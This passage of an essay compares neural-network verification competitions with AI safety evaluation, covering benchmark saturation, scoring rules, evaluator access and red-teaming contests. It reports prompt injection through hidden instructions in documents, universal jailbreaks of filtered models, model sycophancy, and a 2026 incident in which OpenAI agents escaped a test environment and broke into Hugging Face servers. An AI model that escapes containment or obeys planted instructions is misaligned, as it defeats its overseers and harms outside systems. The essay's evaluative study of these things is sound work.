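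Saturation of this kind was common by 2026, and most of the regular track now tests the leading tools only for mistakes. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and nine tools solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing problem. Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN left only 209 of 3,373 instances unsolved, 190 of them in five image-classification benchmarks.

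A solved benchmark can stay for as long as half of the entrants vote for it, and a team that scores 100 points on it has good reason to vote for it. Easy problems are useful because they give new teams somewhere to start, but someone has to keep adding hard ones.

One way to keep a benchmark from being too easy is to filter it. The α,β-CROWN team removed from its CIFAR-100 image benchmark the images that plain CROWN could already prove. CROWN, the simple method at the core of the team's tool, computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. The team filtered its vision-transformer benchmark, ViT, in a similar way and also removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample. Removing those images makes false claims of proof harder to detect. When ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 ViT properties as proved and the next best tool reported 123,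 nobody had a counterexample to check ACT's results against.

ReluSplitter, from Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes old instances harder instead. It rewrites a network to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same outputs, by turning stable ReLU neurons into unstable ones. A neuron is stable if its argument stays on one side of zero for every permitted input, so a verifier can replace it with a straight line. If the argument can cross zero, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to consider two cases or accept looser bounds.

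The toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1, shows how this is possible. Its one-line proof worked because both neurons are stable. Now replace ReLU(x) with

*ReLU( ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5 ).*

For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t, so the expression inside the outer ReLU is still x and the network computes the same function as before. But x − 0.5 is negative for some inputs and positive for others, so both new neurons are unstable. A proof by cases then has to treat x below 0.5 and x above 0.5 separately, and the number of cases multiplies when there are many such neurons.

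Li and Nguyen applied ReluSplitter to instances from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and gave the rewritten versions three times the original time limit. The resulting benchmark was in the extended track in 2025 and moved to the regular track in 2026. There it separated the mid-ranked tools well, with PyRAT solving 94 of the 120 instances and Vanderbilt University's NNV solving 57. But α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, so it could not separate the top tools even in its first year on the regular track. The difficulty is also artificial. No engineer would deploy a network with its neurons split this way, and a verifier built to recognise the pattern could perhaps undo it.

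Konstantin Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training, new in 2026, looks for difficulty that is already there. Certified training means training a network so that its robustness becomes easier to prove. Kaulen took six image classifiers trained in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000. Kaulen then sampled ten properties per network according to running time:

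| α,β-CROWN's running time | Properties per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Not solved in 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

This worked much better as a test of the leaders. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN's 63% success rate here corresponds to about 95% on the full set of properties, because Kaulen deliberately chose six times as many unsolved cases as chance would have produced. Kaulen also defined "hard" by what was slow for one entrant, which should, if anything, have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, but it still came first.

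### How much a simple tool can solve

Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, whose proofs rely on CROWN and a refined version of it. SuperSimple is meant partly to expose benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances (46%) on a machine without a graphics processor.

That figure overstates the problem, because safeNLP alone accounts for 823 of the 1,551 solved instances. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple solved just under a third of the instances. It also came much closer to α,β-CROWN on counterexamples (1,007 against 1,182) than on proofs (544 against 1,982). Finding a violation where one exists is mostly a solved problem on these benchmarks, and the sophisticated tools lead mainly because they prove more properties.

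The baseline's results are more useful when viewed separately for each benchmark. On MalBeWare, a malware-classification problem, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances and tied for second place, so there is little left to measure. On the filtered CIFAR-100 set, it proved no properties, which suggests that the filter worked.

### Safety benchmarks without a ballot

Universities, nonprofits and AI companies write the safety benchmarks for language models. Nobody votes on them, and each developer largely decides which scores to publish with a new model, as if each VNN-COMP entrant could pick the benchmarks in its own regular track.

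Upkeep is uneven too. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices that span a benchmark's life cycle. They found large differences in quality and significant problems in widely used benchmarks. Most of the 24 did not report whether differences in score were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to replicate. A larger review by Bean and colleagues a year later suggests that the failure to report statistical significance was widespread. VNN-COMP's benchmarks get some maintenance because the files have to run on a dozen tools every July, whereas a benchmark published with a paper has no such deadline. Reuel and colleagues offered a checklist for benchmark developers and an online collection of assessments designed for continual updating.

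When every verifier solves a benchmark, the organisers lose a way to rank tools. Saturation can have a different consequence in a safety evaluation. If a model solves every task in a test of dangerous capabilities, evaluators can no longer use that test to argue that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. They need a harder test before they can offer any reassurance, and writing one may take longer than training the next model.

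In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much a rising score on a test of good behaviour has to do with safety. They worried that a developer could train a larger model, see its "safety" scores rise along with its other scores, and present the increase as safety research.

They began with a measure of general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. Then they looked for the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ the list of weights, then

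*capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.*

This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with the amount of computing used in training, where they could find or estimate it.

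| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of stronger models | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
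| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard the first four rows are capability benchmarks under another name. In the last two rows the sign matters. A higher score always means safer behaviour, so more capable models were more sycophantic, and nobody could pass off a larger model as progress there. (Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, two of the researchers, had helped to write both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, so the method did not spare their own work.)

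The choice of formula can change what a benchmark measures even when the topic stays the same. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another assigns 95% and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score, about 0.09 compared with 0.24, because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

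A safety property still matters when more capable models have more of it. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues can accept this, because their claim is about whether safety research deserves credit for the improvement. The improvement would have come anyway, so it is not evidence that safety research worked, and working on it takes effort away from problems that making models larger will not fix.

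A more damaging objection concerns the statistics. The 26 models ranged from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and several belonged to the same families. Across such a wide range, scores on almost any test that requires reading comprehension will correlate with capability. A regulator usually wants to compare two models of similar capability, and the correlation among such models could be much weaker. A particular training method could also improve truthfulness in one model even if the correlation across models is high. Ren and colleagues make this point about the Brier score, which they consider potentially useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

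Their evidence about how developers use benchmarks is stronger. Some questions in BBQ are ambiguous, and a model that jumps to an answer may reveal a stereotype. In a second set, the text supplies the answer. BBQ's creators included this second set only for contrast, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on it as a safety metric. In VNN-COMP, such a benchmark would have counted towards the main ranking only if half of the entrants had agreed.

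Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. This would show how much of a safety score comes without any special effort, much as SuperSimple does for verification scores. Their own figures describe the chat models of 2024, and someone would have to recompute them for each new generation.

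## Who runs the tests and under what conditions

In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, each team ran its verifier on its own computers and reported the results. Brix and colleagues report that the computers had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory. When there is a time limit, a slow computer can turn a proof into an "unknown", so nobody could tell how much of a good result came from the method and how much from the machine. That did little harm in a friendly event without a ranking, but the organisers wanted a real comparison the following year.

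### One budget for every tool

In 2021 the organisers began running the tools themselves. They rented computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and each team chose between two types that cost about the same. One had 48 virtual processors and 384 GB of memory but no graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. The other had 8 virtual processors, 61 GB of memory and a GPU. Teams now sent in scripts that installed and started their tools, rather than results, and the organisers ran them after the deadline.

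A common price lets each team choose the hardware that suits its method. Identical machines would have been simpler, but they would have favoured some methods over others. The common price also ties the rules to Amazon's price list, so a price cut for GPUs would entitle a tool to more computing power without any change in the tool. By 2026 the choice of rule hardly mattered, because ten of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list, including all of the top eight, used the same type of GPU machine.

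Some tools take several seconds to load their software or access the GPU before they can start on a problem, so the organisers time every tool on trivial networks and count its fastest run as its start-up overhead. In 2026 they used this figure to adjust the time limits. ACT had the longest overhead, at 10.9 seconds, and safeNLP allows only 20 seconds per instance, so without the adjustment, start-up would have used more than half of ACT's time on each one.

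In 2021 many of the tools failed to install at first, and the organisers and teams had to debug them together by correspondence. In 2022 the organisers replaced most of this correspondence with a website. A team entered the location of its code, the exact version and any extra installation steps, such as getting a licence. The system then rented a new AWS machine, installed the tool, ran it on the chosen benchmarks and shut the machine down. The team could watch the log during the run and test as often as it liked, on the same type of machine the organisers would use for the final run.

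Brix and colleagues note that automation made room for more benchmarks. It also left the organisers with fewer decisions about individual tools, which is important because many organisers have tools of their own in the competition. Entrants have to trust an organiser to try hard when debugging a rival's installation by hand, whereas a script treats every entrant the same way, and the results are public.

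In 2026 the organisers published the evaluation platform so that teams can set up a copy on their own servers. They gave cost as a reason. If 13 tools had each used the full six hours on all 30 benchmarks, one complete run in 2026 would have taken 2,340 hours. At about three dollars an hour, the price that Brix and colleagues give for 2022, that puts a rough ceiling of $7,000 on the cost. The final run probably cost less, since tools skip benchmarks and finish many instances early, but the teams' test runs add to the total. The organisers acknowledge that the published platform helps only teams with a suitable server, and they asked anyone without one to tell them.

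The money has come from a changing group of sponsors:

| Year | Where the tools ran | Who paid for the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The teams' own machines | The teams |
| 2021 | AWS, installed by hand | Lu Jin Family Foundation |
| 2022 | AWS, automated | Lu Jin Family Foundation; SRI Lab at ETH Zurich for test runs |
| 2023 | AWS, automated | No separate sponsor named |
| 2024 | AWS, automated | CEA-List |
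| 2025 | AWS, automated | CEA-List and MathWorks |
| 2026 | AWS, automated | SafeIntelligence and MathWorks |

The foundation's gift also covered cash prizes in 2021, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). Some of the later sponsors had an interest in the outcome. CEA-List, a French public research institute, develops PyRAT, which came third in 2026. MathWorks sells MATLAB, which CORA and NNV require. The SRI Lab's own tool, MN-BaB, came second in the year the lab paid for everyone's test runs. However, none of these arrangements gave a sponsor a say in the scores, and sponsors can do little to influence an automated run on public files.

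The teams still control one important condition, which is how they set their tools' parameters for each benchmark.

### Passing or failing at ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP teams went on running their own tools for longer, and the competition added a check afterwards. *ARCH-COMP17 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2017) describes how this worked in the first year. Teams had applied 13 tools to the benchmarks and presented their results at the workshop. Taylor Johnson, who later helped to found VNN-COMP, then asked them for installation instructions and tried to repeat the results on his laptop, a Microsoft Surface Pro with 16 GB of memory. In about a week he checked ten tools, all of which passed, but he did not have time for the other three.

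Academic conferences that run similar checks usually rate a submission from one to five on each of three criteria: how many of the published results it can regenerate, how clear its instructions are, and how well its developers documented it. Johnson used the same criteria but published only a pass or a fail. He did not compare speeds, and the laptop he used would have been poorly suited to doing so. One tool, Flow*, ran in a separate virtual machine with a single core and half the memory the others had.

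The work soon outgrew one person with a laptop. The table counts a tool once for each category it entered, except in 2017.

| Year | Edition | Checked, all passed | Where the checks ran | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1st | 10 tools | Laptop | 1 week |
| 2018 | 2nd | 25 entries | Laptop | 2 weeks |
| 2019 | 3rd | 21 entries | Laptop, with containers | 2 weeks |
| 2022 | 6th | 25 entries | One AWS machine, with containers | 4 weeks |
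| 2025 | 9th | 11 entries | Shared server, automated | Not given |
| 2026 | 10th | 11 entries | Shared server, automated | Not given |

*ARCH-COMP18 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2018) listed missing and incompatible software among the usual problems. The following year, the rules asked for Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, such as the right versions of other people's software. *ARCH-COMP19 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2019) shows that 16 of the 21 entries complied. Some installation problems remained, but Johnson found the evaluation much simpler.

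In 2022, the repeatability evaluation still took Johnson four weeks. His *ARCH-COMP22 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2022) proposed either a committee with a member from each category or an automated system. A committee would have meant participants checking one another's work, but he considered this a minor concern in a friendly competition. He had been in that position himself in 2019, when one of the two neural network tools he checked was NNV, which he had helped to write.

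The ARCH-COMP organisers introduced automated evaluation in 2023. Ladner (2025) describes the process in *ARCH-COMP’25 Repeatability Evaluation Report*. A team uploads its tool in a container, and a server with a 64-core processor runs it and returns a log and the results. The team can correct any problems and resubmit. Once the team is satisfied, the system publishes the tool and results in an archive, where anyone can repeat the run with a single script. In *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) call the competition the 13th, but that is the number of the host workshop. ARCH-COMP began in 2017, so 2026 was its tenth edition.

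Nobody failed the check, partly because it was voluntary. Several competing tools stayed out of it in 2018 and 2019, and the reports list only those that took part. The evaluator also helped with installation, and in 2022 a couple of teams passed after sending logs of their own runs, because their software had special requirements. So a pass mostly meant that someone outside the team had got the tool to work and had seen the reported results. This is a modest standard, but Johnson started from the problem that other people often couldn't reproduce a computational result, and sometimes even the researchers who had produced it couldn't.

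The shared server made speeds comparable, but fewer entries reached it. In 2026, four of ARCH-COMP's seven categories had no submissions to the automated system. The reports do not explain why. One possible reason is that building a container that runs without help takes more work than sending instructions to a colleague. Some of these categories, such as theorem proving with hand-guided software, may also be hard to automate.

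### Access on the developer's terms

In AI safety evaluations, the developer of a frontier model holds the model, runs most of the tests itself, and decides which outsiders may test it before release and how much access they get.

With the least access, an evaluator sends prompts to the same service that customers use. A version without the usual safeguards is more useful for measuring dangerous capabilities, because a refusal can hide a capability. Evaluators may also want to see the model's written reasoning, test earlier versions from the same training run, or ask the developer what it found in its own tests. Each of these requires a separate agreement, and the developer can decline any of them.

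Governments have negotiated some access to companies' models for testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. Later that year the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The agreements were voluntary, and the companies still decided whether to release their models.

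METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published some of the conditions it worked under. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI gave it background information and access to the model's reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report. METR noted that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. VNN-COMP's entrants also help to prepare and review the competition report, but no team can stop the organisers from publishing its score.

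METR probably made a sensible trade. Without the reasoning and the background information, it would have had less to report, and it told readers about the approval condition. But readers can't know what an evaluator would have written without such a condition.

### Attempts at a common test

Several groups have tried to work more like VNN-COMP by running the same tests on several models or having several testers follow the same plan, and each has solved part of the problem.

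The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies from about ten countries and the EU, has run joint exercises since November 2024. In the first, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, participants tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often it made up facts that were not in a text it was given. The second, led by Singapore, covered two models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and a language model judge the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the language model as a judge both varied with the language and the kind of harm, so a difference between two languages could come partly from the grading.

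In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes turned to agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. One group studied fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another studied cybersecurity. The institutes said they were more interested in problems with the testing method than in the models' results.

That makes the exercises closer to ARCH-COMP's repeatability check than to a contest between models. When institutes in several countries follow the same plan and get different answers, they learn something about the plan. The first two exercises also avoided the access problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But this meant they couldn't examine the closed models that companies were about to release.

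OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's closed models in the early summer of 2025. Both published their results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's publicly available models and relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that the safeguards would not interfere with the testing.

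OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but they were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. The OpenAI models answered more often but made more things up. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most of its simulated scenarios, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

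Some of these findings favoured the competitor, which makes them more believable, since Anthropic had nothing to gain commercially from praising o3. But each company used scenarios it had developed while working on its own models, and a scenario that is realistic for one model may confuse another. OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company had different access to its own models and knew them much better than the other's. VNN-COMP had a similar problem when teams proposed their own benchmarks, but every tool there ran on everyone's proposals, whereas here each company chose the whole test for the other.

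AILuminate comes closest to VNN-COMP's arrangement, with an outside organisation, MLCommons, that writes the test, runs it and publishes the grades. MLCommons is an industry consortium best known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate. Half of the prompts form a practice set, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test. A group of language models judges whether each answer breaks the written standard.

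The grade depends on how a system's rate of bad answers compares with that of a reference, which MLCommons built from small open-weight models that did well on the test. If the reference fails on 2% of the prompts, a system that fails on less than 1% is "very good", one between 1% and 3% is "good", one between 3% and 6% is "fair", and anything worse is "poor". Only "excellent" has a fixed threshold, at fewer than one bad answer in a thousand. No system reached it in the first published results, in December 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "very good", GPT-4o and the largest Llama model got "good", and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, got "poor".

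The secret half makes it harder to train a model on the test, and the outside organisation ensures that every system faces the same prompts. AILuminate achieves this uniformity by using single-message prompts, so a model that refuses at first but gives in after ten minutes of argument could still do well. The test covers harmful answers to ordinary users, but not most of the questions that worry governments about frontier models, such as whether a model could run a cyberattack by itself.

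Public red-teaming competitions test AI systems against persistent attackers, which a fixed list of prompts does not. In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute held a contest in which participants tried to make AI agents from several companies break their rules in 44 realistic settings, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or only about one in thirty, but for most of the forbidden behaviours, participants succeeded against nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts.

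The success rate alone is a poor guide to how an agent would do in use, since it depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. Comparing agents is more informative because the same crowd attacked all of them under the same rules. Zou and colleagues found little relation between an agent's resistance to attack and its size or general capability. This counts in the competition's favour by the standard Ren and colleagues proposed for safety benchmarks, because a developer could not expect a better result just from training a larger model.

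A developer can also run its own competition. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by new filters, and set eight levels of questions that the filters should block. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. Anthropic published the results and paid $55,000 in prizes. The test was demanding, but Anthropic had chosen the model, the questions and the grader, and other companies' filters have not necessarily faced a similar test.

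### Auditors whom the companies hire

In the United States, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Basu (2026) was less impressed in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summing up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

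The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then promised that each would have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 for controls meant, among other things, to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the same date, each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

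All six companies would have an outside auditor at the same time, which is more than any earlier voluntary arrangement achieved. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The deadline applies only to hiring them. The commitments Stan lists also include no common test, minimum level of access or duty to publish. The auditors could therefore do different jobs, and readers would be unable to compare their conclusions, just as they could not compare the running times from the first VNN-COMP.

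The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but they have accounting standards and can lose their licence for ignoring them. AI auditors have no equivalent yet, so much will depend on what each contract allows.

A dispute at OpenAI two months earlier had shown how much outside testing can depend on people inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company and that Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang,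 a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI described the matter as a breach of trust. In the Associated Press account, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed the specific violations.

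The three tell it differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that the reason she was given was her access to an executive's email, which she said the company had granted her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

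The public record is not enough to tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material, and an outsider can't judge a violation that nobody has described. But employees who deal with an auditor now have to consider what happens if the company later objects to how they did it. Written rules on what staff may share with an auditor would protect both sides, and OpenAI could more easily show that someone had broken them.

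### Which obstacles are technical

Cost is an obstacle to outside testing, but a smaller one than it looks. VNN-COMP can run 13 tools for a few thousand dollars because a verifier needs one computer and nobody has to read its answers. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities may take specialists, realistic computer networks to attack and long runs with an expensive model, as well as the effort of elicitation. That expense will be a burden for a nonprofit or a small government institute. But developers already pay for such tests on their own models, so letting an outsider run some of the same tests should add only modestly to their costs. Shared software such as Inspect reduces the added cost further.

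VNN-COMP depends on public networks but accepts closed-source tools. PyRAT, for example, is closed-source and runs on the organisers' machines like any other tool. A frontier model can similarly be tested without giving the evaluator its weights, and most outside testing already works this way. An evaluator who needs more than a customer's access can work on the developer's own systems under supervision. This requires engineering and careful security, since stolen weights can't be recalled, but it does not require the developer to choose the questions or approve the report.

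Dangerous content is the obstacle with no real counterpart in verification. A counterexample in VNN-COMP is typically a slightly altered picture of a traffic sign, and the organisers can post thousands of them online. A good test question about making a biological weapon may help someone who wants to make one, and a jailbreak that still works may also be useful to them. Safety evaluation organisers therefore have to withhold the tests and publish only totals, so outsiders can't check the grading and a trusted body has to do it for them. AILuminate's secret prompts show that an organisation other than the developer can keep a test confidential, and government institutes can handle classified material that MLCommons could not.

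Incentives, rather than these three obstacles, mainly explain why the developer should decide whether a test takes place and what happens to the result. A research group enters VNN-COMP because it wants to be compared. A high ranking helps it publish and recruit, and a low one does it little harm. An AI company takes a larger risk, because a bad result can delay a product or lead to a lawsuit, while a good result may add little to what the company has already announced. A company that takes the test and does moderately well may also look worse than a competitor that refuses it. The White House accord may help with this problem, since six competitors have made the same promise.

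Even in verification competitions, where the stakes are low, teams don't always participate fully. Brix and colleagues noticed a large and growing gap between the number of teams that registered for VNN-COMP and the number that submitted a tool, and suspected that having to support every format and benchmark discouraged teams. Johnson wrote in 2019 and again in 2022 that the organisers of ARCH-COMP were considering making the repeatability check compulsory. Four years later, most of the competition's categories still had no tools in the automated system.

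## How results are scored and what the scoring rewards

A VNN-COMP team that skips a benchmark gets zero points on it, and so does a team whose tool answers "unknown" every time. Only a wrong answer can cost points. Under the 2026 rules in Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong verdict. The organisers add up a tool's points on each benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool gets 100:

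*benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points ÷ the best tool's points).*

The final score is the sum of the benchmark scores.

The penalty determines how sure a tool should be before it answers. If a verdict has probability p of being right, answering gains 10p points on average and loses 150(1 − p). The two are equal when

*10p = 150(1 − p), so p = 150/160 = 93.75%.*

Below that level, "unknown" is the better answer. The penalty was 100 points in 2021 and 2022, which put the break-even point at 100/110, or 90.9%. Raising the penalty by half moved the threshold by less than three percentage points. The organisers would have to deduct 990 points for a wrong answer to demand 99% confidence.

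*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules for that year, which fall between the first scoring system and the current one.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct counterexample | 10, or 1 if a simple search also finds one | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong verdict | −100 | −100 | −150 |
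| Bonus for fastest and second-fastest tool | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | None |
| Break-even confidence, without bonus | 90.9% | 90.9% | 93.75% |

In SV-COMP, the software contest that VNN-COMP took as a model, a tool loses 32 points for declaring a faulty program correct and 16 for a false alarm. But a correct proof earns 2 points and a correct alarm earns 1, so the break-even confidence is 94.1% for both answers.

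VNN-COMP deducts the same 150 points for a false proof and for a counterexample that fails the organisers' check. A false proof could lead to an unsafe network being used in an aircraft, whereas an unusable counterexample would annoy an engineer. Agate, the 2026 entrant with the custom parser, had a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers marked 955 of its answers wrong, and it finished with zero points despite 254 correct proofs.

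### Small benchmarks and broad tools

Because every benchmark counts equally, an instance in a small benchmark is worth far more than one in a large benchmark. The cersyve benchmark, which concerns networks that certify the safety of control systems, has 12 instances, and safeNLP has 1,080. If the best tool solves every instance, each cersyve instance is worth 100/12, or about 8.3 points, and each safeNLP instance about 0.09. In 2026 SuperSimple finished 15 points ahead of ACT, less than the value of two cersyve instances.

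A wrong answer also lowers the score more in a small benchmark. In 2025 CORA answered 11 of the 12 cersyve instances correctly and one wrongly, which gave it 110 − 150 = −40 points and a benchmark score of zero. If it had answered "unknown" instead of giving the wrong answer, it would have scored 91.7. CORA also made one mistake on safeNLP that year, which lowered its score on that benchmark by about 1.4.

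Because scores are rescaled to the best tool, one tool's dubious answers can lower every other tool's score. In the official 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues, NNV got credit for proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, so α,β-CROWN, which solved 129, scored 67.9 instead of 100. NNV's developers had added a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the lead. When the organisers rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding in the counterexamples, 19 of NNV's 190 proofs turned out to be wrong. NNV's score on the benchmark fell to zero and α,β-CROWN's rose to 100.

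Adding up scores across all benchmarks favours tools that can read every benchmark. Bright, from the University of Kent, handles only certain networks built from ReLUs and entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. On those 11 it scored 1,000.5 points, slightly more than PyRAT's 995.4. But PyRAT also entered the other 13 and came third overall, while Bright came seventh. The pattern goes back to the start of this scoring, when the tools that entered all or almost all of the benchmarks did best overall, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*.

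Rewarding support for many types of network is reasonable if the aim is a tool that practitioners can use on any network. But it puts new ideas at a disadvantage, because a research group with a much better method for one type of network has to spend months supporting other types before the ranking reflects it. FastBATLLNN, a fast verifier for networks with a particular lattice structure, could compete on only one benchmark in 2022, so it could earn at most 100 points.

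### Easy counterexamples and speed

In 2021 a counterexample was worth only 1 point if random testing or a simple attack could also find one. To show what random testing could do, the organisers included results from randgen, a program that uses no verification method. It found 28 of the 47 counterexamples in ACAS Xu and scored 1.5 on that benchmark. It would have scored about 13 if each counterexample had been worth 10 points.

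The reduced value for instances that a simple attack could solve had disappeared by 2022. It was awkward because it depended on which attack was chosen, and a slightly better one would turn many 10-point instances into 1-point instances. Without it, however, a tool can collect many points by running a standard attack. In 2026, 662 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances had counterexamples, and SuperSimple found them all. Those counterexamples earned it 61 points on the benchmark, not counting any points for proofs.

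The speed bonus gave 2 extra points to the fastest tool on each instance and 1 to the second fastest. The bonus could matter a good deal when tools solved the same problems. On ACAS Xu in 2021, four tools each solved 185 instances, but their scores ranged from 90.7 to 100 because of speed alone.

The organisers had dropped the bonus by 2025 without giving a reason in their reports, but earlier results show two problems with it. One was measurement. The organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time, and in 2021 they found that ERAN, from ETH Zurich, started faster without its GPU than with it. Using a separate correction for each mode raised ERAN's total from 581.1 to 643.4. Another tool, OVAL, scored about 582 either way, so the choice of correction decided which of them came third, and the organisers gave third place to both.

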